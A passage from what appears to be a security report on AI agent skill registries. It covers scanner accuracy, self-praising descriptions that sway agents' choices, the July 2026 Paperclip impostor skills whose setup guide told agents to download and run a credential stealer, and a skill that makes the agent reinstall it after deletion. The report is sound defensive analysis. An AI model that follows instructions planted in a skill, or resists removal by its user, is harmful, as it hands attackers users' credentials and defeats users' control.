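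ClawScan gave the final verdicts after receiving the scanners' results. If it tends to label a skill malicious when VirusTotal does, the 72.8% may show only that ClawScan follows VirusTotal. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and call the verdicts a "silver standard", meaning automatic labels that no human has confirmed. Xiong and Zhang object that weak overlap doesn't by itself show that scanners complement each other. Scanners may seldom flag the same skills because they do different jobs well or because they make unrelated mistakes, and someone has to look at the skills to tell which is the case.

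### What a clean verdict is worth

Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience review 180 skills. The reviewers judged each skill independently, without seeing the scanners' output, then discussed those they disagreed on. They concluded that 69 deserved a flag and 111 didn't.

A flag here meant the skill raised a definite concern, for instance about privacy or money, that a human should review. It didn't mean the skill was malicious. Access to sensitive data wasn't enough for a flag if the skill disclosed that access and took suitable precautions.

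The 180 skills came from a pool of 276, and the results describe only that pool. To judge the same files the scanners had seen, Xiong and Zhang accepted only skills whose June version exactly matched a copy in an archive frozen on 20 March. This excluded more than half of the June listings, which were created after that date, and any skill that had changed since. The pool also lacked skills that ClawHub had already removed, so the results would leave out any of the worst skills that the scanners had caught early. The pool is less than 0.5% of the skills that all three scanners covered.

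Xiong and Zhang estimated two rates for each scanner across the pool: sensitivity, the share of flag-worthy skills that it flagged, and specificity, the share of the other skills that it passed. They weighted each sampled skill by the number of pool skills it represented. Sensitivity ranged from 21.67% for static analysis to 61.06% for the language-model scanner, so even the best scanner missed nearly four in ten of the skills that the reviewers would have flagged.

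These rates also show how much a user learns from a clean verdict. Let *p* be the share of skills that deserve a flag, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The chance that a skill with a clean verdict deserves a flag anyway is

*p*(1 − *Se*) / [*p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)*Sp*]

The published rates imply that *p* is about 38.8% in the pool. Among 1,000 such skills, 388 would deserve a flag and 612 wouldn't. The language-model scanner would miss 38.94% of the 388, or 151 skills, and correctly pass 81.28% of the 612, or 497. Of its 648 clean verdicts, 151, or 23%, would go to skills that deserve a flag.

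The same calculation for each scanner, starting from 38.8%, gives:

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Deserves a flag, after a clean verdict | Deserves a flag, after a scanner's flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 23% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 34% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 36% | 51% |

A clean VirusTotal verdict lowers the chance of a reviewer flag by less than three percentage points, partly because VirusTotal scans for malware, while the reviewers were looking for anything that needed a second opinion. A skill that sends more data than it discloses could deserve a flag without containing malware.

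The estimate for the language-model scanner is uncertain too. The chance after a clean verdict would be about 18% if the scanner's sensitivity and specificity were both at the favourable end of their 95% intervals, and about 28% if both were at the unfavourable end.

On this evidence, requiring a clean verdict from all three scanners wouldn't have made a user any safer than requiring one from the language-model scanner alone. Among the skills that none of the three had flagged, 24.16% deserved a flag, slightly more than among all the skills that had passed the language-model scanner. The difference could easily be chance, because only 25 skills in the pool passed that scanner and failed another. Requiring three clean verdicts would also have ruled out 39% of the skills that all three scanners covered.

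If flag-worthy skills are rarer in the registry than in the pool, they are also rarer among the skills that get a clean verdict. Whatever their share is, a clean verdict multiplies the odds (the number of flag-worthy skills for each skill that isn't) by (1 − *Se*)/*Sp*, which is 0.48 for the language-model scanner and 0.89 for VirusTotal. If only 10% of skills deserved a flag, about 5% of those the language-model scanner passed would still deserve one. This assumes that the scanner performs as well on other skills as it did on the pool, which nobody has tested.

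Nor can the sample show how often the scanners miss skills that are actually malicious, because the reviewers' flags covered much more than malice.

### Five malicious skills that stayed up

Between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were ClawHub's main checks, Unit 42 identified five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted the skills.

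Two of the five posed as assistants for TradingView, a website for financial charts, and installed password-stealing software on Macs. They used the same fake setup step as the ClawHavoc skills, but the scanners missed both. One had a Pass from ClawHub and the other had no verdict.

The third, omnicogg, was still available in mid-May with a clean result from VirusTotal, although JFrog had publicly exposed it in March. The scanner missed it, but anyone at ClawHub could have acted on JFrog's report.

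The other two made money for their publishers without installing malware. One, money-radar, gave users advice on banks and brokers and told the agent to always use the publisher's referral links. It fetched its product list from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation, much as AIR changed its documentation page. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator could buy the token cheaply first and sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. An antivirus engine would find nothing to flag in either skill, so a reviewer has to ask who profits from the instructions to recognise the harm.

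The five skills show that a malicious skill can pass screening, but they don't give a failure rate because Unit 42 doesn't state how many skills it examined. Unit 42's parent company also sells protection against such skills. The five date from before 1 June, when ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen its skills, so they don't show how well the current screening works. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that malicious skills altered by researchers have also evaded scanners in tests.

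### The scanner makers' reply

The people who build and run these scanners don't claim that a clean result certifies a skill. When ClawHub added VirusTotal scanning, its maintainers warned that it was "not a silver bullet" and that cleverly hidden instructions might get through. OpenClaw now tells users that its audits are "not a guarantee" and that they should install only what they understand and trust. *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners*, a technical guide, recommends running both SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner because no single engine catches everything.

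Koc and colleagues argue that a warning should not be treated as an accusation. About a third of the skills that ClawScan judged clean still had a warning from SkillSpector. One of them openly copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's own login. The user can see from the warning how much access the skill has and decide whether the task justifies that access.

Koc and colleagues also give an example in which the publisher was known. An OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku television devices, and ClawScan rated it suspicious because it accepted commands through routes that its description didn't make clear. They consider the skill genuine and the warning justified. A user who relied on the maintainer's name alone would have missed the problem, so a scan is worth having even when the user trusts the publisher.

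The reply fairly describes what scanners are for. In Xiong and Zhang's pool, the language-model scanner lowered the risk, cutting the odds by about half, while VirusTotal made almost no change. "Lowers risk" covers both results, and users can't tell from the word "Pass" which one they are getting. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show what each scanner examined, in which version, and where it reached no result, instead of combining everything into one badge.

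ClawHub's rules also leave the hardest decisions to users. In Koc and colleagues' data, ClawScan judged 0.3% of skills malicious and 37.8% suspicious. OpenClaw's guide advises reading the findings before installing a suspicious skill. Users who understand the findings may learn a lot from them, but many users look at the verdict because they can't judge the skill themselves.

### What the publisher writes about itself

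That leaves the description, which users may read sceptically but which agents rely on heavily when they search for skills themselves. Saha and colleagues tested whether a publisher could exploit that reliance by praising its own skill.

The study used 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. Each skill was given four variants, each with one sentence added to the description and no change to what the skill did. The added sentence was a claim that the skill was the best for its purpose, an instruction to the agent to choose it, a claim that it was actively maintained, or a claim that it was trustworthy, such as "This skill is trusted by cybersecurity teams."

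An agent then received a realistic request, such as a question about the user's recent workouts, and had to choose between the original and one variant. The researchers ran five requests for each variant, or 2,000 trials per model, on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B. On average, the agents chose the variant 77.6% of the time. The expected rate would have been about 50% if the extra sentence had made no difference.

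Every model preferred the variants, and the preference held for every kind of sentence. Claims of being the best and direct orders to choose the skill worked better than claims of trustworthiness, so the 77.6% overstates the effect of a trust claim on its own. None of the printed examples uses the word "verified", although the claim to be trusted by cybersecurity teams is similar.

Part of the effect may come from the variant's name. In the examples that Saha and colleagues print, the variant also has "-pro" added, as in travel-manager-pro, and an agent might prefer a "pro" version whatever its description said. A trial with the new name and the old description would have separated the two effects.

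The choice was also between skills that did the same thing, so an agent lost nothing by following the description. The experiment therefore shows that self-praise can decide between equivalent skills, but not that an agent would pick a poor skill over a clearly better one. An attacker could still create a seemingly equal choice by copying a popular skill, adding something harmful where the agent wouldn't look at first, and writing a more flattering description.

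### Why "verified" has to come from somewhere else

The odds calculation for scanners also explains why the word "verified" in a description is worthless as evidence. Seeing the word multiplies the odds that a skill is harmful by

(share of harmful skills with the word) / (share of harmless skills with the word)

This ratio is probably close to 1, and it could be higher, because anyone can type "verified" and an attacker has at least as much reason to do so as an honest publisher. The word would be reassuring if the ratio were well below 1, as it would be if harmful publishers found the word hard to use. Some of the publishers who write "verified" have been through a check, but the reader can't tell which.

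Verification can count as evidence only if it reaches the agent through a channel the publisher can't write to. The prefixes in Google's Agent Registry and the verified publisher names in OpenAI's directory meet this condition.

An agent's language model receives both the registry's information and the publisher's description as text. If the registry adds the line "publisher verified: yes" above the description, an impostor can type the same line into the description, and the model may not keep track of who wrote which line. It is safer for the software around the model to read the registry's record and remove unverified skills before the model sees any descriptions.

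Suppose a user asks her agent to find Alder's invoice-reader. The impostor's copy is described as "Official Alder skill, verified and trusted by finance teams", and the genuine one as "Reads totals from invoices". A model that compares the two descriptions may well choose the copy. If the software first looks up which account the registry has confirmed as Alder's, the copy never reaches the model.

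Software can also treat a false claim that might persuade a model as a warning sign. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* checks for skills that claim system authority even though their signer has a low trust rating. This check works only if the skill is signed and someone has rated the signer.

ClawHub may eventually sign its own verdicts. Koc and colleagues' diagram of its verification process shows signing as the last step before publication, but in June this was only a proposal. A signature would let an agent's software confirm that ClawHub had issued a particular verdict for a skill's exact files, so a publisher couldn't fake a Pass.

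A publisher's name taken from a source separate from the plugin's description is only as reliable as the check made by whoever controls that source. On ClawHub, a plugin's owner name appears to come from the registry even when a squatter has taken it. Underhill reports that Manifold Security, the firm that investigated, found no malicious code in the plugins it reviewed, many of which could run code and act for an agent. Software that ignored the plugins' descriptions and relied on the owner name would still have accepted a plugin from someone with no connection to the organisation named.

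## The July 2026 skills.sh campaign: approval outlasts what was approved

ClawHub stores the skills it lists, but skills.sh, the directory run by the web-hosting company Vercel, only links to them. An author puts a skill in a GitHub repository, and it appears in the directory once people install it with Vercel's command-line tool. In July 2026 an attacker listed copies of genuine skills this way, let their installation counts grow, and then changed the files to steal passwords and keys.

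The main source on the campaign is Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Zenity sells security for AI agents, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out, but public records independently confirm parts of Zenity's account.

### Clean copies, then one new file

The attacker used a GitHub account called karli-paperclip, which was first publicly active on 2 July. The attacker imitated Paperclip, which people use to run a "company" staffed by AI agents, and Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser. The real Paperclip project is on GitHub under paperclipai. The attacker created an organisation called getpaperclipai, copied all of the project's source code there, including its skills, and registered a domain that spelled the name with an extra p.

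By 5 July skills.sh was recording installations of the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals. The next day the attacker hid a downloader in the repository's server code but left the skills unchanged. On 11 July the attacker added a file called setup-installation.md in seven places and edited the skills to send agents to it whenever Paperclip wasn't installed.

In the file, the attacker claimed to describe the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine package. The file included a command that downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. The program searched more than 100 standard locations for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent the attacker whatever it found.

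Agents open supporting files only when they need them, so the harmful command did not appear in most sessions. Someone who read only SKILL.md would have seen an ordinary reference to a setup guide. Some skills also sent the agent to another skill that led to the guide.

On the day of the change, the copies ranked eighth on skills.sh's list of trending skills, with 46,600 installations across six skills. By 21 July, skills.sh's *paperclip-board* (2026) listing showed 130,500 installations for that skill alone, three GitHub stars and the label "Originally from paperclipai/paperclip". The label correctly identified the source of the text, but a user could easily have taken it to mean that the genuine project backed the listing.

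### What the 1.7 million figure counts

By 2 August the counters for the whole family totaled more than 1.7 million installations. Zenity Labs stresses that this isn't the number of users and that the lab doesn't know how many victims there were. Li and colleagues repeat the figure without that caveat.

Vercel's tool reports each installation to skills.sh, which filters out repeats only within the hour, according to skills.sh's *Privacy*. If one machine can add one installation per skill per hour, a machine that reinstalls all six skills every hour adds 144 installations a day. About 420 such machines could have produced the entire total in four weeks. These could have been companies' automated build systems rather than the attacker's own machines, because such systems often start from an empty machine and reinstall everything for each job.

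The genuine skills had far fewer installations. At the end of April, the *paperclipai/paperclip* page on skills.sh showed 312 for all nine. The copy had hundreds of times as many but only three stars, so much of its count probably came from automation, though the figures don't show who ran it.

An installation also didn't necessarily lead to theft. People who installed the skills before 11 July got clean files, and from then on, theft still required the agent to follow the setup guide or run the altered Paperclip software.

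### Caught on PyPI within hours

The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Others spotted browser-use-headless in under two hours on 13 July and paperclip-ai within an hour on 20 July. Zenity found the skills late on 1 August, three weeks after they turned harmful.

OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), an entry in a public software vulnerability database, records that Amazon's scanning service, Inspector, and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first package. Their reports are dated less than ten minutes apart. Mańkowski noted that the attacker quickly tested the stolen credentials. Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026), a copy of the entry for the second package, assigns that package to the same campaign.

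The reports don't explain the difference in speed, but several things probably contributed. PyPI stores the files it distributes, so outsiders can scan exactly what users will receive. The first package contained the password-stealing code itself, separated from the ordinary code by about 90 blank lines, while the skill contained only a command that fetched a program from the attacker's server. The packages were also new uploads, which scanners check anyway, whereas the harmful skills arrived as edits to existing listings.

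Downloads of both PyPI projects continued until 26 July despite the early detection, although some may have come from mirrors and researchers.

Vercel had described safeguards that should have caught the skills. According to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, published in February, a language model checks every installed skill, and checks it again when its files change, for encoded commands and unexplained downloads that run immediately. A second system looks for suspicious growth, such as a new skill from an unknown repository that reaches the top ten without anyone mentioning it elsewhere. The July skills appear to fit both descriptions.

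Neither Zenity nor the press coverage explains why these safeguards failed. The reviewer may have accepted the command because the setup guide gave a reason for it. The rules may also have changed since February. skills.sh now says that partner companies audit skills, and it excludes a skill only if it fails every audit. Under that rule, one lenient scanner can keep a skill listed, and skill scanners seldom agree.

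By the end of 13 July, the public OSV entry listed the domain that received the stolen passwords. The skills' setup guide contained the same domain, so anyone who had searched the listed skills for it could have found these skills 20 days before they came down.

Checking the installation source would also have helped. In April, Socket's *paperclip* (2026) flagged a different skill for Paperclip because its installer didn't match the official publisher. That audit identifies the exact version it examined, so a reader can tell it doesn't cover later changes.

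The second PyPI package also shows the limits of provenance. Its public source code was a harmless decoy, and an automated workflow in the repository published to PyPI a prebuilt package that the attacker had uploaded by hand. A provenance record naming that workflow as the publisher would have been accurate, but reading the repository's source code wouldn't have revealed what was in the package.

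### Approval attached to a name

Vercel calls skills.sh "a leaderboard, not a registry", but people still find and install skills through it. The site relies on GitHub to decide who owns a name. GitHub gives an unused account name to the first person who requests it, without checking whether that person is connected to a project with a similar name. The attacker could therefore register getpaperclipai in minutes, and skills.sh displayed the name unchanged.

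Other registries rely on other services in the same way. TanStack's *Get Listed on the Registry* describes a directory that finds skills inside packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and indexes each new version automatically. Its users rely on npm's accounts and names instead of GitHub's.

Linking also affects who receives reports of a problem. skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises users to report problems with a skill in its author's GitHub repository. This relies on the author being honest, and for these skills the reports would have gone to the attacker. The site also has a contact page.

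Someone who installs a skill usually approves it once. Li and colleagues explain that this approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so whoever edits the skill later inherits the approval. A user who read every file on 8 July and found nothing wrong would have been right, but three days later the same skill name led to different files.

postmark-mcp had shown the same weakness in September 2025. It was an npm package that let agents send email through a service called Postmark, though Postmark hadn't made it. Its publisher released 15 versions that worked as described, then added a line that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address. The publisher had built a real record of harmless releases, and users who accepted the next update had no separate reason to check it. Li and colleagues consider the problem worse for skills,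 because nothing in the format tells users that an installed skill has changed.

Vercel's tool stores where each skill came from and a hash of its folder, according to Skills CLI's *lock files*. Skills CLI's *update system* compares that hash with the hash of the folder on GitHub and, if they differ, reports that an update is available. On 11 July, the attacker's edit would therefore have appeared as an ordinary update.

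### One skill under four policies

Suppose a firm read paperclip-board on 8 July and approved it. The files it approved are version 1, and the files after the 11 July edit are version 2. The firm's update policy determines which version it runs next.

If the firm follows the latest version, it gets version 2 at its next update without anyone having to approve it. This policy delivers security fixes fastest and takes the least work, but the firm's reading of version 1 offers no protection once the files change.

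The firm could instead pin a commit, a snapshot of a whole repository at one moment. Its software would then keep fetching the files of 8 July, whatever the attacker added later. Vercel's lock file doesn't record a commit, according to the documentation for skiletto, a tool that imports such files. Astro's *lockfile* describes a tool that records one and marks each skill as either pinned or updated automatically.

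A commit pin preserves everything in the snapshot, including parts that nobody read. By 8 July the repository's server code contained the hidden downloader, even though the skills were clean. If the firm had reviewed only the skill's folder and later run Paperclip from the same snapshot, the pin would not have protected it from the attack.

If the firm pins version 1's content hash instead, its software refuses any other files, whether they come from the original publisher, a new repository owner or a mirror. But a hash can't retrieve the old files, so new employees couldn't install the skill after 11 July unless the firm had kept a copy.

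The hash also has to cover the whole folder. The check in auto-skill's *lock file* compares only the contents of SKILL.md, so it would miss an edit made only to a supporting file such as the setup guide. Even a hash of the whole folder wouldn't cover an outside page like the one AIR changed.

Under the last policy, the firm's software requires approval again whenever any file changes. The tool ski shows the user what has changed before it updates a skill. On 11 July the reviewer would have seen a new file with a command to download and run a program. Such a command is much easier to notice in a short list of changes than in a whole repository, but someone still has to understand the changes.

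| Policy | What the firm runs after 11 July | When a genuine security fix arrives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest version | the altered skill, from the next update | at the next update | nobody checks the changes |
| Pin a commit | version 1 | when someone moves the pin | missed fixes, including for the rest of the snapshot |
| Pin a content hash | version 1, if it kept a copy | when someone approves a new hash | missed fixes and failed installations |
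| Ask again on any change | version 1, until someone approves version 2 | when someone approves it | staff time, and approval out of habit |

Pinning a version protects against a publisher who turns hostile, but it also blocks fixes from an honest one. GitLab lists a high-severity flaw in the genuine Paperclip server that could let an attacker run commands, which is fixed in version 2026.416.0 and later. A firm that had pinned an older version and forgotten about it would still have the flaw.

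Asking for approval again whenever a skill changes takes more time as the number of skills grows. Suppose a firm uses 40 skills, each of which changes twice a month. At ten minutes per change, one reviewer needs about 13 hours a month. If each of 200 employees had to approve every change instead, they would get 16,000 requests a month in total, and most would soon approve them without reading. It makes more sense for one team to review each change and pass on the approved version.

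Li and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the software asks for approval only when an edit could change a skill's behaviour by more than a set amount. Reviewers would then not have to approve spelling corrections. But changes in behaviour are hard to measure, because a small edit can matter a great deal. On 30 July the attacker moved one of the downloaders to a new server by adding three characters to its address. A useful threshold would have to treat any new address or command as important, however short the edit.

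Whether a firm should pin a version or follow updates also depends on the publisher. A firm that follows updates trusts whoever controls the name, now and in future, instead of relying on its own review of particular files as it would with a pinned version. Following updates may be reasonable for NVIDIA's signed skills, because NVIDIA is a known publisher. The firm had no such reason to trust getpaperclipai, so its approval should have covered only version 1.

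### Waiting before a new version installs

Some package managers now let users delay installing new versions, typically by one to three days, so that others have time to find problems first. This isn't yet common for skills.

A delay helps only if it is longer than the time someone needs to discover the harm. With a one-day wait, nobody would have installed either PyPI package before the first report. Even a three-day wait would have failed on skills.sh, because it would have ended on 14 July and Zenity didn't find the altered skills until 1 August. The PyPI packages were reported sooner because people and scanners were already examining new uploads there. If nobody examines a new version during the wait, users get the same attack a few days later.

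Delaying updates also delays fixes. A firm can exempt urgent security updates, but it shouldn't let the publisher decide which ones are urgent, because an attacker would label a harmful update urgent. An independent advisory, such as the one for Paperclip's server, is a better reason to skip the wait.

### When a name passes to someone else

A name can also lead to different files when its owner changes. If a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address, but someone else can usually register the old name. If they then create a repository with the same name as the original, the forwarding stops, and anyone who still uses the old address gets the new owner's files. GitHub permanently retires the names of some popular repositories to prevent this, but smaller projects don't get that protection.

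Li and colleagues list claiming an abandoned name as one way to hijack a repository, along with stealing a genuine publisher's credentials. They point out that people who already trust the skill then receive the harmful files as a routine update. A policy of following the latest version would accept the new owner's files by mistake, but neither kind of pin would.

Registries that manage their own names face the same choice when someone deletes a skill. If a registry frees the name after a fixed period, such as 90 days, an attacker knows when to claim it. Retiring the name permanently is safer, but it keeps honest newcomers from using it.

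Vercel merges the installation counts of a skill that appears under several names or repositories, so that authors keep their ranking when they rename or move their work. It doesn't describe how it confirms that the same person controls all the repositories. If it matched an impostor's repository by mistake, the impostor would inherit the original author's installation count.

Names can also mislead without a change of owner. In May, the leaderboard on skills.sh's *The Open Agent Skills Ecosystem* included four repositories called "superpowers", each from a different account. Three of them had between 38,600 and 39,100 installations. These may have been legitimate copies of a popular collection, but a user who remembered only its name would have had to guess which account to trust. The Next Web reports that Zenity also found hundreds of reserved names that were still empty, apparently held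 for future attacks.

Li and colleagues describe skills that tell agents to run software packages that have never existed. A language model invented the package names while writing the skills. An attacker can register a package under one of those names, and the skill will then install it, even though no one has edited the skill.

### What the removal reached

Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the reported listings, skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. Removing the repository from GitHub mattered more because other directories pointed to it. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Paperclip Board*, for example, had repeated the listing in mid-July with a command to install the skill. Once the repository was gone, that command should have stopped working, even if the directory kept the page.

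This is an advantage of linking, as long as nobody else keeps the files. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that after ClawHub removed malicious skills from its registry, the skills remained in a public GitHub backup that many people copied for their own use.

Neither removal affected skills that people had already installed. An installed skill is a folder on the user's machine, and the agent reads it from there without checking whether the registry still lists it. Developers may also have saved the folder in their project's repository, so their colleagues would have received the skill without installing it. Li and colleagues note that the Agent Skills format has no way to send a withdrawal notice to these copies. A faster response by Vercel would have reduced new installations but left existing copies in place.

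Users therefore have to delete the skills by hand, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* also warns. Deleting a skill may not be enough. The Next Web reports that another skill Zenity examined contained a direction for the agent to rewrite its own standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill after a user deleted it.

Deleting a skill also doesn't recover stolen passwords. Zenity advises companies to treat a machine as compromised if the attacker's program ran on it, and to replace every password and key the program could have reached if they can't rule that out. It published the hashes of the harmful files so companies can search for them. A hash search finds only exact copies, and Zenity lists three versions of the setup guide alone, so companies should also search their network records for the attacker's domain.

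## Genuine credentials, malicious releases: when a known publisher is compromised

The attacker on skills.sh had to imitate Paperclip because he couldn't publish under its real name. Someone who takes over a publisher's key, account or release system can publish under the real name with a valid signature, even though the publisher never meant to release the files. This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, which develops free JavaScript libraries that web developers install from npm.

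### Six minutes on 11 May

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each. According to TanStack's own account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and one of the project's automated checks ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it. That run left altered files in a store that the release system also used. When the release system next started, it picked up those files, and the attacker's code published to npm using the system's own permission, without stealing a maintainer's npm token.

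| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 10:49 | the attacker proposes a change |
| 11:29 | the altered files enter the shared store |
| 19:15 | a maintainer accepts someone else's unrelated fix, which starts the release system |
| 19:20 | the first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 19:26 | the second set appears |
| about 19:50 | an outside researcher reports the attack and lists 14 of the packages |
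| about 21:00 | TanStack finishes checking all 295 of its packages and starts marking the 84 versions as unsafe |

Installing any of these versions ran a program that stole passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm. The program then looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. SLSA (2026), a project that defines levels of security for build systems, reports that the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

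### What the provenance recorded

The malicious versions had valid provenance. According to SLSA, the records correctly showed that a GitHub-hosted machine had built each package from the repository TanStack/router, using the project's release workflow on its main branch. But the records couldn't show that an outsider's code was running inside the process. A company that accepted only packages from the expected repository, builder and workflow would have accepted these.

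Some reports said the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3, but according to SLSA, npm's provenance meets only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that no build can access the signing credentials or alter stored files that another build will use. SLSA is defending its own standard, but the attack did depend on stored files shared between builds. Level 3 wouldn't help if an attacker got harmful code into the source itself, because the system would then build the harmful version.

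New packages appeared on npm even though both release runs had failed. The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so the normal publishing step never ran. This mismatch was the best clue to the attack, and it was outside the provenance. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes.

TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outsiders. TanStack says the outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes, but its own timeline shows 24 minutes from the second set of releases and nearly 30 from the first. TanStack also admits it was somewhat lucky that the attacker broke the tests, since the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

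This weakens one of NVIDIA's arguments for signing skills. NVIDIA contends that users should check the files cryptographically after download, not just rely on an association with a known publisher. The TanStack malware would have passed such a check. NVIDIA's documentation also describes signing as a way to confirm that the released skill is the one somebody reviewed. That works only if nobody else can use the key. An attacker who took over a skill publisher's release system could sign a folder that no reviewer had seen.

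Skills have one advantage over npm packages in this situation. The TanStack malware ran during installation, so removing a package afterwards was too late. Installing a skill normally only copies a folder, and the agent doesn't read the full instructions until a task requires them. If a publisher recalls a skill within a few hours, many people who installed it may not have used it yet.

### Signed malware on Windows

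Windows programs have carried publishers' signatures for much longer than skills have. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) examined how malware came to have valid signatures. The researchers selected 153,853 signed files from Symantec antivirus records covering 10.9 million computers. To avoid false alarms, they counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus engines had flagged it. They found 325 malicious files, of which 136 had malformed signatures, mostly copied from other programs. The other 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates.

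| How the attacker obtained the signature | Certificates |
|---|---|
| used a genuine publisher's stolen key | 72 |
| infected developers' machines, which then signed the malware | 3 |
| obtained a certificate in another company's or person's name | 22 |
| obtained a certificate through a shell company | 5 |
| not classified | 9 |

A better identity check could have prevented the 27 fraudulent certificates, but not the other 75 cases, because those certificates belonged to the publishers they named. Likewise, a skill registry is still exposed to stolen keys even if it verifies every publisher's identity perfectly.

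The researchers inferred the split between theft and fraud. They assumed that a key was stolen if its certificate had signed both harmless programs and malware, so a theft could look like fraud if none of the publisher's harmless programs were in the data. To check, they wrote to 23 publishers. All eight who replied said they had used the certificates for their own software, and five hadn't known about the abuse. One said that all its developers had access to the machines where it kept its keys.

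A much larger study suggests that stolen keys may account for a smaller share of abuse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected more than 3.2 million signed malicious files, including adware. They could determine the type of abuse for only 602 of the 23,252 certificates that came from publicly trusted issuers. Attackers had stolen the key in 284 of these cases (47%) and obtained the certificate by fraud in 318. With so many certificates unclassified, neither study can establish the true proportions, but both found many stolen keys and many fraudulently obtained certificates.

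The three infected-developer cases in the 2017 study also show how far one compromise can spread. The malware, Induc, copied itself into programs as developers built them, and the developers then signed and distributed those programs. Kim and colleagues found it on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which belonged to developers who used the affected tools.

### One publisher, three registries

Registries can spread a compromised skill in a similar way. Suppose three registries, North, South and West, offer Alder's popular invoice-reader because they consider Alder reliable. A thief uses Alder's key to release a harmful version at noon. Alder notices and removes the files from its own repository at 3 p.m.

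North copies each new version automatically once the signature check passes. It removes the harmful version at 5 p.m., after reading Alder's warning. South only links to Alder's repository, so its listing stops working at 3 p.m. West copies North's catalogue once a day, at 4 p.m., so it picks up the harmful version an hour before North removes it and keeps it until the next afternoon.

| Registry | Installations per hour | Hours available | Harmful installations |
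|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| South | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| West | 20 | 24 | 480 |
| Total | | | 900 |

These figures are invented, but they show why wide distribution is risky as well as convenient. If Alder had offered the skill only on its own website, with five installations an hour, the thief would have reached 15 machines by 3 p.m. Three registries listed the skill because of Alder's reputation, and this gave the thief access to their users. West is the smallest registry but causes the most harm because it is the slowest to pass on the removal.

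West relied on North, and both North and South relied on Alder, so nobody examined the noon release. A user who finds the skill in all three registries might also mistake the listings for three independent endorsements.

Withdrawing the key would help, because the signature is the same wherever the user gets the skill. If Alder's key is withdrawn at 3 p.m. and every installer's software checks for this, North's later installations and all of West's fail, and the total falls from 900 to 300. The software has to check because withdrawing the key doesn't change the signature.

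### Expiry, timestamps and revocation

A certificate's expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but on its own it would also invalidate every old release. Windows publishers avoid this with trusted timestamps, in which an independent service signs the program's hash together with the current time. The timestamp shows that the publisher signed the program before the certificate expired, so the signature remains valid afterward.

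Timestamps can keep signatures valid after the certificates expire, even on malware. By the time of the 2017 study, all 111 abused certificates had expired, but 109 of the 189 malware samples still had valid signatures.

That leaves revocation, in which the certificate's issuer announces that the certificate is invalid from a certain date. Suppose a certificate is valid from *tᵢ* to *tₑ*, and the issuer revokes it as of *tᵣ*. A signature with a trusted timestamp *tₛ* remains valid if

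*tᵢ* ≤ *tₛ* ≤ *tₑ* and *tₛ* < *tᵣ*

The issuer has to choose *tᵣ* but may not know when the theft happened. Say Alder gets its certificate on 1 January and signs version 1 on 3 March. A thief signs a harmful version on 12 May. Alder signs version 2 on 20 May and discovers the theft on 1 June.

| Revocation takes effect on | Version 1 | Harmful version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | rejected | rejected | rejected |
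| 12 May | valid | rejected | rejected |
| 1 June | valid | valid | valid |

No revocation date would invalidate the harmful version and leave both of Alder's versions valid, so Alder has to sign version 2 again with a new key. Real issuers have faced the same choice. After attackers signed the Stuxnet worm with a stolen key, the issuer revoked the certificate from the day of that signing, which also invalidated the publisher's later programs. For seven other certificates in the 2017 study, the issuers chose dates that were too late, so the malware's signatures remained valid.

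Issuers often do not revoke certificates used to sign malware. Kim and colleagues found that issuers had revoked about 15% of the certificates with stolen keys, 41% of those obtained through identity theft and 80% of those obtained through shell companies. The rate may be lowest for stolen keys because revoking those certificates also harms an honest publisher. In the newer and much larger dataset, Zhao and colleagues found that issuers had revoked 17.56% of the certificates that had signed malware.

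Even a correct revocation works only if it reaches the user's machine. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, reported failures in distributing revocations that left software accepting revoked certificates. Issuers usually either publish a signed list of revoked certificates for software to download periodically or run a server that software can query about one certificate at a time. The downloaded list may be out of date, and the server may be unreachable.

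To learn that a publisher's key has been withdrawn, an installer's software therefore has to:

1. verify the signature itself, since the mere presence of a signature file proves nothing;
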